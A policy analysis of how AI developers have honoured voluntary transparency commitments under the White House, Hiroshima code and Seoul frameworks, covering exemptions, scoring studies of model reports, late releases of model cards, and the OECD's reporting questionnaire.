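The White House exemption is the narrowest. Companies should report their safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That phrase appears only in the item on safety evaluations, so the exemption doesn't cover limitations, societal risks or the results of adversarial testing. The commitments don't exempt commercial secrets. The September text adds that companies should respect privacy laws and contracts, but only in the passages on red-teaming and information sharing.

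The Hiroshima code's exemption is in action 4, where reporting "should safeguard intellectual property rights". Action 3, on transparency reports, has no exemption, but it gives only examples of what the reports should contain, so a company can leave some out. The code permits companies to withhold information, but the OECD requires them to do so in questionnaire answers, which it publishes without screening. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says organisations "must not include" confidential or proprietary information. Under separate rules, the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD can request supporting information that it will not publish.

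The Seoul exemption is the broadest. According to AGORA's copy, companies may withhold details if publishing them would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. It isn't clear whether "out of proportion" applies to both grounds or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, companies could withhold details whenever publishing them would increase risk at all.

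The clause allows an exception only "insofar as" publication would do the harm, so a company with one dangerous detail should still publish the rest. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* read it more loosely, to mean that companies need not provide "any information" in such cases. The exemption also covers only paragraphs I to VI, not the promise to publish a framework or paragraph VIII, so a company can't use it to avoid explaining how outsiders are involved.

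Two invented findings about Norvale 4 show how far each exemption goes. For this purpose, assume that all three texts apply to the model.

In the first case, testers discover that the model can supply a missing step in making a dangerous pathogen. The White House and Seoul wording would allow Norvale to withhold that step, and few people would object. The Hiroshima code has no explicit exemption for dangerous information, but its call to share information "responsibly" supports withholding it too. This would not justify hiding that Norvale had tested for biological risk, or its general conclusion, since neither helps anyone make a pathogen.

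In the second case, outside testers get past the model's safeguards in one attempt out of three, and Norvale fears it will lose customers if it publishes the figure. Under the White House text, it has no excuse for withholding the figure, which is a result of adversarial testing. Under the Hiroshima code, it could cite intellectual property, but that is a poor excuse because a failure rate isn't obviously an invention or a trade secret. Under the Seoul commitments, Norvale could call the figure commercially sensitive and decide for itself that the harm to its business outweighs the benefit to society. It should then give the figure to a trusted actor, but it chooses which one and doesn't have to tell the public that it has done so.

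## Did companies publish the model reports promised to the White House?

Most signatories published something about their main model, but few published everything they had promised the White House. In the first comprehensive study, Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic had covered every item by the end of 2024. They didn't look at when reports appeared, and in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a report.

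### How Wang and colleagues kept score

The study splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies each to all 16 companies, making 480 judgements. Wang and colleagues set a cut-off date of 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, model cards and usage policies. They then ran a scripted search for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and read the pages it returned.

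A company scored 1 if the researchers found enough public evidence and 0 if they didn't. A 0 can therefore mean that the company did nothing, that it acted but published nothing, or that the researchers missed the evidence.

The two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements, which all four authors then discussed. Wang and colleagues call the agreement substantial, which is a little generous. Roughly half of the final scores are 1s, and two people who each gave 1s at random half the time would agree on about half the judgements. I wouldn't read much into a one-point difference between two companies.

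OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average is 53% in the preprint's abstract and 54% in Wang and colleagues' conference version. The individual scores add up to 256 out of 480 points, or 53.3%. Both abstracts also give an average of 17% for the security of model weights, but the results section gives 22.9%. The difference is exactly the three points that Palantir received automatically because it isn't a frontier developer, so the abstracts were probably written before the decision to award them. For public reporting, the averages, individual scores and written justifications all match.

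### What the companies reported

Seven of the 30 indicators cover commitment 6, the promise to publish reports. The companies earned 72 of the 112 available points, an average of 64%.

| Item | On the White House list of what a report should include? | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | No, heading only | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | No, heading only | 15 |
| Appropriate uses | No, heading only | 12 |
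| Limitations | Yes | 12 |
| Societal risks | Yes | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | Yes | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | Yes | 5 |

The companies did best on the items least firmly requested in the White House text. They earned 90% of the points for the three items that appear only in the commitment's heading, and 45% for the four that the text lists as contents of a report. Companies have their own reasons to publish some of this material. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards a company for describing what its model can do. A list of forbidden uses also gives a company grounds for closing a customer's account, while publishing a failed safety test has no such commercial value.

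Five companies earned the point for safety evaluations, which required reporting tests for severe risks, such as chemical and biological weapons or child safety. The White House text isn't limited to severe risks, so a company that had tested only for toxic language could keep its promise by reporting that. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety results of a milder kind and didn't earn the point. Neither did Apple, which reported how harmful human reviewers found its model's output. With these companies included, ten of the sixteen had published some safety evaluation.

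The low score for adversarial testing is harder to excuse, because the White House exemption doesn't cover the results of those tests. Amazon, Google and Meta described how they had tried to make their models fail, but Wang and colleagues found that none of them gave the results. Apple lost the point for the same reason, but its case is less clear because Wang and colleagues note, in the justification for a different indicator, that Apple did publish its model's response rate to adversarial prompts.

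| Company | Score for public reporting | Items without credit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 of 7 (100%) | None |
| Amazon, Google | 6 (86%) | Adversarial testing |
| IBM, Nvidia | 6 (86%) | Safety evaluations |
| Cohere | 5 (71%) | Safety evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Meta | 5 (71%) | Societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Microsoft | 5 (71%) | Safety evaluations, societal risks |
| OpenAI | 5 (71%) | Limitations, appropriate uses |
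| Salesforce, Stability AI | 4 (57%) | Safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Adobe, Inflection | 3 (43%) | The same three, and appropriate uses |
| Palantir, Scale AI | 3 (43%) | The same three, and limitations |
| Apple | 1 (14%) | Everything except capabilities |

### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI had the highest score overall but placed in the middle of this table. The system card for o1, its flagship model at the time, earned the points for safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. OpenAI lost the point for limitations because the card discussed "a number of safety challenges" but didn't describe the model's limitations comprehensively. It lost the point for appropriate uses because its usage policies covered only prohibited uses.

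Cohere got the same total score as OpenAI, though it earned only one of the three safety points. It got credit for disclosing limitations because it stated which languages its model supports. Google got the same credit for a short section at the end of its technical report. Yes-or-no scoring doesn't distinguish brief disclosures from long ones, and here the researchers seem to have held the more detailed document to a higher standard. They acknowledge that binary scores can leave out valuable information.

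They also seem to have judged OpenAI and Meta differently on societal risks. Meta lost the point for this because its card for Llama 3.3 covered cyberattacks, child safety and weapons but not fairness or bias. OpenAI received the point for assessing weapons risks and the model's effects on different occupations. Weapons testing did not earn Meta the point, though OpenAI may have deserved it on other grounds.

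A company could earn points without publishing a model report. Adobe earned its three points with a press release, a web page of known limitations and its user guidelines. Inflection earned its point on inappropriate uses with its terms of service. Companies had promised to publish a report on each significant release, but Adobe's documents show only that some of the information was somewhere on its website.

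A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Some of the flagships in the study may not have needed a report. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small language model hardly at the industry frontier. Palantir and Scale AI mostly don't build models, and Wang and colleagues judged their software products, AIP and Donovan. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Judging a company only by its flagship model can also overstate how much it disclosed, because a company that documented its flagship thoroughly but published nothing about its next three models would get full marks.

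### Companies' own claims of compliance

At least eight signatories have published accounts of how they are meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagree with some of them. Meta said it met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers credited that material under public reporting, but for information sharing they required more than what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as evidence that it encourages people to report problems. The researchers gave it no credit because it hadn't specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

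Both disputes concern other commitments, but the same problem applies equally to model reports. Readers learn very little from a company's statement that it complied if the company itself decides what counts as compliance and offers no proof. Wang and colleagues prefer Anthropic's page, which lists particular actions for each commitment, though they stress that this format doesn't show the actions were sufficient.

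They recommend more precise wording, public verification, and commitments tailored to each company's role. A promise to report on new models makes much more sense for OpenAI than for Palantir. The White House took a similar approach in its separate 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

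The commitments set no deadline, so a report counts as late here if the company published it after the public could use the model. The reports for four models released in 2025 were notably late.

| Model | Public release | First report | Did the White House promise apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 22 days later | Debatable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later | Almost certainly |
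| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None at launch, and none planned | Probably not |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August, 42 days later | No, xAI never signed |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case. Google made the promise in July 2023 and later advertised the model as ahead of its competitors "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn concluded that the promise almost certainly covered the model.

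Google defended the "experimental" release as a limited one, meant to gather feedback before the full launch. But according to TIME, it had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google also said it had finished its safety tests before release, which would mean it already had results to publish on 25 March.

Google released the model card on 16 April, along with a "preview" version of the model that PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes as essentially the same model. The card was six pages long according to Fortune and eight according to TIME, and it had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, after the public had been using the model for 34 days, Google published a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. Google concluded there that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous.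 It published a longer report in late June.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty UK parliamentarians had signed it, and the number has since risen to 63. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model. They based their complaint on the Seoul commitments and didn't mention the White House.

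In its reply, Google gave TIME some details that it had left out of the model card. Its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it on 25 March. TIME reported this five months after the release.

Deep Research, an OpenAI tool released in February 2025, also went 22 days without a report. According to TIME, OpenAI responded that it had done "rigorous safety testing" beforehand. Like Google, OpenAI defended its testing but did not explain the delay. OpenAI has a better argument on scope, because the White House promise covers models and the company could call Deep Research a product built on one.

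OpenAI published its report on time that same month. In its system card for GPT-4.5, dated 27 February, OpenAI (2025) announced the release of a "research preview" and summarised the safety evaluations done before it. OpenAI evidently didn't consider a preview too early for a report, which makes Google's explanation a few weeks later less convincing.

OpenAI broke with its usual practice by releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to a news report carried by AllSides. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, according to Fortune. I think this is a fair reading of the White House text, but it also shows how little the text covers. Software developers were the obvious customers for GPT-4.1, and they needed to know its weaknesses as much as they would a flagship model's.

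**Grok 4** came out on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft, which offers the model to its cloud customers. Eight days later, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that there was still no system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", but on 29 August TIME wrote that xAI had still not released any safety report. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. There may also have been an earlier version, since this one is marked as an update.

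xAI was under no obligation to the White House, although it had promised at Seoul to report its models' capabilities and limitations. It couldn't easily have borrowed OpenAI's defence either, because it wrote in the card that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". Customers who find Grok 4 in Microsoft's catalogue also get a second opinion. Microsoft tested the model and found it less aligned than the others it offers through the same service, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

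Meta published its model card for Llama 4 on time, but critics complained that it was short and lacked detail, much like Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Reports on newer models

Companies have continued to publish model reports in 2026, including Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra.

xAI has made reports a habit since Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November and describes the model as already available in the company's apps. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed on 7 April, with tests for misuse, loss of control and dangerous capabilities.

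The company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, has changed its view of what a model report is for. In the Grok 4.5 card, it states that the "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations, so that readers know where it is most useful. That is closer to a product guide than to the safety report critics wanted for Grok 4. But the roughly 40-page *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still includes sections on jailbreaks, child safety, weapons and self-harm.

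The date on a model card is weak evidence that the card was available on release day. A company can finish a card before posting it, as may have happened with Grok 4, or replace it without keeping the original online. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed substantially within 12 days, so the later version is a poor guide to what users knew at first. Because no official register lists release dates and report dates, outsiders have to work out the timing from news coverage and archived pages. Journalists tracked the timing for Gemini and Grok 4 because the reports were missing, but they have less reason to record when a report is published on time.

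### Did the promise change what companies did?

Companies would have published some of these reports without the commitment. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement in July, and Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 earlier that month. The commitment was based at least partly on what the leading companies already did.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69% across all the commitments, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. For public reporting alone, the averages were 76% and 61%. No company in the September group got credit for reporting evaluations of severe risks. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months made the difference. They suggest that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better.

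But they measured the companies only once, at the end of 2024. To find out whether the promise had an effect, they would also have needed scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. xAI offers a rough comparison, since it publishes model cards but promised the White House nothing, although it did sign the Seoul commitments.

Wang and colleagues also cite an MIT Technology Review article from the first anniversary of the commitments. The magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and six replied. It found signs of progress on red-teaming and watermarking (marking content as AI-generated), but less on public reporting. That might mean the reporting promise had little effect, or that companies that already published reports had less room to improve.

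The best argument that the promise mattered is that critics could quote it. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn could contrast the missing Gemini report with what Google had promised. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told them that such failures were particularly disappointing from companies that had volunteered to publish. Google published its model card a week after their article. But it had already told them on 2 April that a card was coming, and the card came out alongside the preview version, so the article may have made no difference.

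The US government was also unlikely to pressure Google by then. Donald Trump's administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and favoured lighter regulation. It left the voluntary commitments in place, but I have seen no sign that it asked Google for the missing report.

If the promise had an effect, it would most likely show in information that companies had little other reason to publish. Every signatory described its model's capabilities, which helps sell the model. Only five published the results of adversarial testing, and the promise can't have prompted all of these disclosures, because OpenAI had already described its red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023.

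## What did the Hiroshima code's reporting system produce?

Unlike the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code now has a common questionnaire, run by the OECD, and a public site for the answers. Organisations filed 25 sets of answers in 2025, and 31 on a revised form between June and September 2026. The 2025 answers mostly describe how organisations manage AI risks in general and rarely include test results.

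### How the code got a questionnaire

On 15 March 2024, G7 ministers issued a declaration in Trento, Italy, asking the OECD to find a way to track the code's use. The declaration, excerpted in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's timeline *Hiroshima AI Process*, calls for "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring" how organisations apply the code. The monitoring would cover only organisations that had voluntarily committed to the code.

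The OECD helped draft a questionnaire, with advice from companies, universities and civil-society groups. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested it in a pilot between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. The G7 members received the results on 18 September. The plan for the rest of the year was to streamline the text, look for overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for participating organisations.

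The pilot draft followed the code action by action. For instance, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) has a separate section on risk evaluation under action 1. In the final version, the OECD grouped the questions by theme and listed the relevant actions beside each heading.

Seventeen organisations also helped to shape the questions through a task force. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists all seventeen, including many of the best-known Western developers: Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

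The OECD launched the finished questionnaire on 7 February 2025 in connection with the Paris AI summit. Organisations describe themselves in their answers, so "monitoring" is too strong a word for the result.

### What the questionnaire asked

The original form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions |
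|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 |
| 6. Research and investment in AI safety and societal risks | 4 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 |

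Nearly every question has a free-text box with no length limit. Only one, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, is marked for a yes or no answer. Several others combine two or three questions. Question 1e starts with whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risk and ends with whether it has incentives for people who disclose vulnerabilities. An organisation could write a page about its bug bounty without saying whether it uses metrics.

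The questions concern an organisation's practices, not its individual models. Question 1c begins "Describe how your organization conducts testing", and gives red-teaming as an example. In question 3a, the closest to the code's action on transparency reports, the OECD asks whether the organisation publishes "clear and understandable reports and/or technical documentation" on its systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Follow-up questions include how these reports reflect significant new releases and what types of information they contain.

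Norvale, the invented company with three models, could answer the main part of question 3a in one sentence: "Yes, we publish a model card with every significant release." That answer describes a policy without mentioning Norvale 4 or any of its test results, so a reader couldn't tell whether the card for Norvale 4 came out on time.

Real answers can be just as general. Data Privacy and AI (2025), a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, answered the first question, on how it classifies risks, using the categories of the EU's AI Act. It first checks whether a system involves a forbidden practice, then whether it is high-risk, and then whether it carries a systemic risk. The procedure is sensible, but almost any organisation that has to follow the Act could give the same answer.

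Each organisation ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. Under the rules for the version 2.0 pilot, OECD staff verify only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information or for acting in a way that doesn't match its answers. But since staff don't assess the substance of the answers, someone else would have to discover the problem first.

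### Who reported in 2025

The first deadline was in mid-April 2025. The OECD published 19 submissions that spring and lists them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Abeja, Amazon, Hitachi, Milestone and TELUS Digital had joined by late November, bringing the total to 24. The OECD counts 25 for the full year.

| Developer | On the task force that shaped the questions? | Submission by late November 2025 |
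|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 60 pages |
| OpenAI | Yes | 30 pages |
| Google | Yes | 28 pages |
| Amazon | Yes | 23 pages |
| Anthropic | Yes | 10 pages |
| Meta | Yes | None |
| Mistral AI | Yes | None |
| Cohere | No | None |
| xAI | No | None |

Meta and Mistral AI therefore helped to shape the questionnaire but didn't answer it. Most of the 17 task-force members hadn't reported by then either. Only six of the sixteen White House signatories (the five in the table and Salesforce) and five of the twenty Seoul signatories reported.

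Two of the Seoul companies, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, could not report because they are based in the United Arab Emirates. It is one of 13 countries whose governments formally support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations the OECD doesn't allow to report. Samsung and Naver could have reported, since another South Korean organisation, Fayston Preparatory School, did. The school's report was 14 pages long, four more than Anthropic's.

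The questionnaire is open to organisations that use advanced AI as well as those that develop it, so a school can take part. Of the 24 submissions, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three belong to the G7 and endorsed the code.

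The submissions range from 9 to 60 pages, with a median of 17.5, according to the appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study. The nine Japanese submissions average 15 pages and the seven American ones 28. But length is a poor measure of substance. TELUS Digital filed the second-longest submission, at 43 pages, but marked multiple sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

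### What the OECD found

The OECD published the first full analysis, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covers the 20 submissions received by then and groups the practices they describe by theme. The OECD's website now associates the analysis with all 25 submissions from 2025, but the last five arrived too late to be included.

According to an OECD summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms focused more on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations relied on user policies or product design to tell people when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical measures such as watermarks.

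Companies that sell to consumers publish model cards and other reports, while those that sell to businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. This finding helps explain why the answers are uneven. A business supplier may tell its customers a good deal that never reaches the public, so the code's call for public reports doesn't suit it very well, and neither does a public questionnaire.

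The OECD presents these findings as facts about what organisations do. On risk management, it writes, "Organisations implement multi-layered strategies". But nobody verified the submissions, so they show only what organisations say they do. Participation was also voluntary, and the companies that took part probably have more to show than those that didn't.

### What participants said in Tokyo

Ema and colleagues, who work at three Japanese universities, interviewed representatives of 11 of the first 19 participants by video in April and May 2025. They spent roughly 30 to 45 minutes with each company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers on the form, though a few were responsible only for its Japanese branch. The interviewees spoke as individuals and on condition of anonymity. On 3 June, most of them met government officials and academics at the University of Tokyo to discuss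 the results.

The eleven companies interviewed are all large. Seven are Japanese, and the other four, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, are American. The eight that didn't take part in the interviews include Anthropic and every participant in the reporting system from Canada, Europe, Israel and South Korea. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how big Japanese and American companies found the process, but they don't show how a ten-person firm found it.

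Many interviewees struggled to work out what some questions meant and how much detail to give. They didn't know whether to write about particular models or company policy. Those whose companies both develop and use AI weren't sure which role to answer for. Several found the form repetitive and too long.

The workload also varied. Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to gather new material internally. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed. Many interviewees still valued this internal work because it made teams agree on who was responsible for what. That benefit is plausible, but it goes to the company, and readers of the submission can't see it.

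Ema and colleagues also noticed that organisations used words such as "safety" and "quality" in different senses, and proposed a shared glossary. Interviewees disagreed about how much more to standardise the reports. One suggestion was a word or page limit, and one participant thought the framework would need some consistency to stay credible. Others pointed out that vague questions had let more kinds of organisation take part.

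### What Brookings found

The largest study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, appeared in January 2026. It shares its main title with an earlier article on the Tokyo interviews, but was written by Miranda Bogen and nine co-authors, mostly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two research and policy organisations in Washington. They reviewed all 24 submissions then available, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those who had designed, completed or observed the reporting process.

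The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample probably leans towards people who follow AI policy, and awareness among other people is likely to be lower.

According to the review of the 24 submissions, thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about models. Two submissions picked at random have only about a 45% chance of having the same scope. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six mainly as deployers, and the other ten as some combination or neither.

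This makes even a simple comparison difficult. Suppose one company writes that it red-teams "all high-risk systems" and another describes the red-teaming of its latest chatbot. The first answer covers more systems and the second probably gives more detail about the testing, but a reader can't tell which company tests more thoroughly.

About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers instead of answering each question separately. Referring back is consistent with the complaints in Tokyo about repetitive questions. Heavy linking is more of a problem because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, some organisations used links in place of an answer, while others used them to add detail. Larger firms tended to use links more, as they have more published material to link to.

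A link isn't necessarily evasive, because a system card contains far more about a model than anyone would type into a questionnaire. Anthropic's ten pages could lead a patient reader to more information than a self-contained submission of thirty. But the reader has to find the relevant passage, and the company may change the linked page later. An annual submission ought to preserve what a company said in a given year, and links undermine this. If a company answers a question about its safeguards with a link to its policy and then weakens the policy, the answer in the OECD's archive will look the same but lead to the weaker policy.

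The submissions also contained few numbers. Organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores that would show how well these worked. Most didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were still trying out. Bogen and colleagues judged that most responses, even the fairly detailed ones, "remained high-level and difficult to verify".

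They partly blame the questions. Many take the form "Does your organization do X?", which encourages a company to confirm only that it has a policy. On privacy, companies tended to say that they had policies but said little about how they remove personal details from training data or prevent a model from repeating what users type. They gave similar answers about accountability.

Some developers of large models sent long submissions that relied on their own published policies but were vague about how those policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that intense public scrutiny may make such companies control their disclosures more tightly. Another possible explanation is that companies that have already published many documents see no reason to repeat what they contain. Smaller organisations often gave more direct answers, especially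 on risk assessment and testing, but some used the form partly as advertising.

Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which had filed submissions, and one co-author had joined Amazon's cloud division by the time the study appeared. The study discloses both facts and states that donations didn't influence its findings. It criticises large developers at least as heavily as anyone else, which counts in its favour.

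### Should anyone rank the submissions?

At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues showed participants a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, and some objected strongly. In slides from that June, the Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025) summed up the companies' preference as "keep HAIP voluntary and non-evaluative". In its July slides, the lab described a narrower objection, that nobody should score the submissions without considering differences between business models.

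One of the participants' reasons was that taking part is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay away. Another was that ranking could penalise companies for honest answers. For example, one question on the original form is whether the organisation has a programme to detect insider threats. A company that answers "not yet" gives readers useful information, but it might score below a rival that writes three polished paragraphs about its culture of security.

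Ema and colleagues accepted much of this. They warned auditors, rating agencies and the press that companies would learn to write for the score, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They wanted readers to give organisations credit for openness when they submit a report, and to judge each submission in light of the organisation's industry and culture. They agreed that verification matters but thought audits might belong in a separate scheme.

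One argument for comparison is that the framework is meant partly to make organisations' measures against risk comparable. Bogen and colleagues argue that the framework will be more valuable once readers can tell the best performers from those with a long way to go, though they don't propose a league table. Without comparison, a careful company gains little from its effort because outsiders can't see that it has done better than its peers. Bogen and colleagues also point out that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. Most of the people who objected in Tokyo worked for companies that would have been ranked, so their objections deserve fair consideration but shouldn't decide the question.

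A single ranking of all 24 would be silly because it would put OpenAI and a preparatory school on the same scale. That problem mostly disappears if the comparison covers only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all develop large models and could answer the same question about them. The worry about honesty remains, though a scorer could reduce it by giving credit for a clear "no" and none for a vague "yes". The score would still measure how well a company answered, not how safe its models are.

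The submissions are public, so anyone can score them without the participants' permission, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House signatories.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) said the new version was meant to be simpler, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses, and to keep up with newer technology such as AI agents, which can plan and act with some independence.

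The OECD's new form, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, deals with several of the earlier complaints. Organisations first state whether they develop models, build applications on them or use them, and may choose more than one role. Each question is recommended for particular roles. For example, the question on sources of training data is aimed at model developers, so a company that only uses a chatbot can probably skip the details.

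The number of questions fell from 39 to 31, though many now have several parts, and the one on cybersecurity has five. The main simplification is that respondents can answer much of the form by ticking boxes, with text boxes for explanation. On risk identification, for instance, they tick the methods they use, such as internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming and public benchmarks. Readers can then see which companies report using outside testers without searching through 60 pages.

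Version 2.0 also includes a question based on the Seoul commitments. Question 1A is about how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks would be "unreasonable", and a footnote cites the Seoul text. Companies that never signed those commitments therefore get the question too. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its general policies or decision criteria instead.

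The form still doesn't require a report on each model. Question 15.A has one box for summaries of red-teaming results and another for summaries of safety evaluations. Respondents tick each box if their public documentation includes those summaries "for any of your AI products". A company with ten models could truthfully tick both boxes even if only one model had a system card containing these summaries. The company should also provide links, which readers could use to see that the other nine models have no system card.

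Numbers remain optional in practice. Most questions have a field where an organisation can name the tools or metrics it uses from a catalogue the OECD maintains, but it doesn't have to give the results. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended more information on whether anyone independent had audited parts of a submission, including who did so and what they found, but the new form has no question about that.

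The tick-boxes in the OECD's new format could also revive the dispute over ranking, because they make it easy to score companies by counting ticks. A company that ticks 15 kinds of testing would look better than one that ticks eight, even if it does all 15 badly. Participants in Tokyo feared this kind of superficial score.

### The 2026 submissions

By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form. The OECD list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and Mistral AI and Cohere, which hadn't. Anthropic and Meta are not on it. At least 14 of the 24 earlier participants pledged to report again.

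The pledges also changed the mix of organisations. France had no submissions in the first round, but French names are prominent on the list, among them the consultancy Capgemini, the advertising firm Criteo and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. The OECD wanted this wider participation, but it adds little information about the handful of companies that build the most capable models.

The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. It received 31 submissions between June and September, more than in the whole of 2025, according to its 23 November post *Inside AI risk management*. But at least 20 of the organisations that had pledged still hadn't reported. The OECD will now include submissions made by 15 January 2027 in its full analysis.

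Reports are supposed to be updated yearly, but most of the first participants filed in April 2025, and the new form didn't open until the end of May 2026. Any participant that waited for the new form left answers online that were more than a year old, and a company may release several major models in that time.

So far the OECD has published only short posts about the new submissions. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, came out on 1 December 2026 and shows the kind of detail the new format can provide. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they deal with agents in their wider risk management. Only eight describe examining the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach, as well as the model. One of the eight, a firm with fewer than ten employees, assesses what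 each AI tool "could do without human action".

Nobody could have produced comparable figures from the 2025 submissions, because the original form had no question about agents. Six organisations that build or use agents didn't report any specific way of identifying the risks, which would have been easy to miss in free-text answers about risk management in general. The OECD counted what organisations reported, so a company that tests every agent for weeks before release and one that has written a two-page policy could count equally among the twenty with specific practices.

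## Did the Seoul signatories publish safety frameworks?

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published a safety framework and six have published none. The other two, IBM and Samsung, have published documents that only partly qualify as safety frameworks. The leading American developers all published frameworks as promised, but these rarely contain thresholds that an outsider could test. At least four of these developers have since weakened their promises about what they would do if a model became too dangerous.

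### Who published, and when?

The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

| Signatory | First published | Status at the deadline | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Published | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023, as a beta | Published | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google | May 2024 | Published | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | June 2024 | Published | |
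| Magic | July 2024 | Published | |
| Meta | February 2025 | Published | Version 2, April 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft | February 2025 | Published | |
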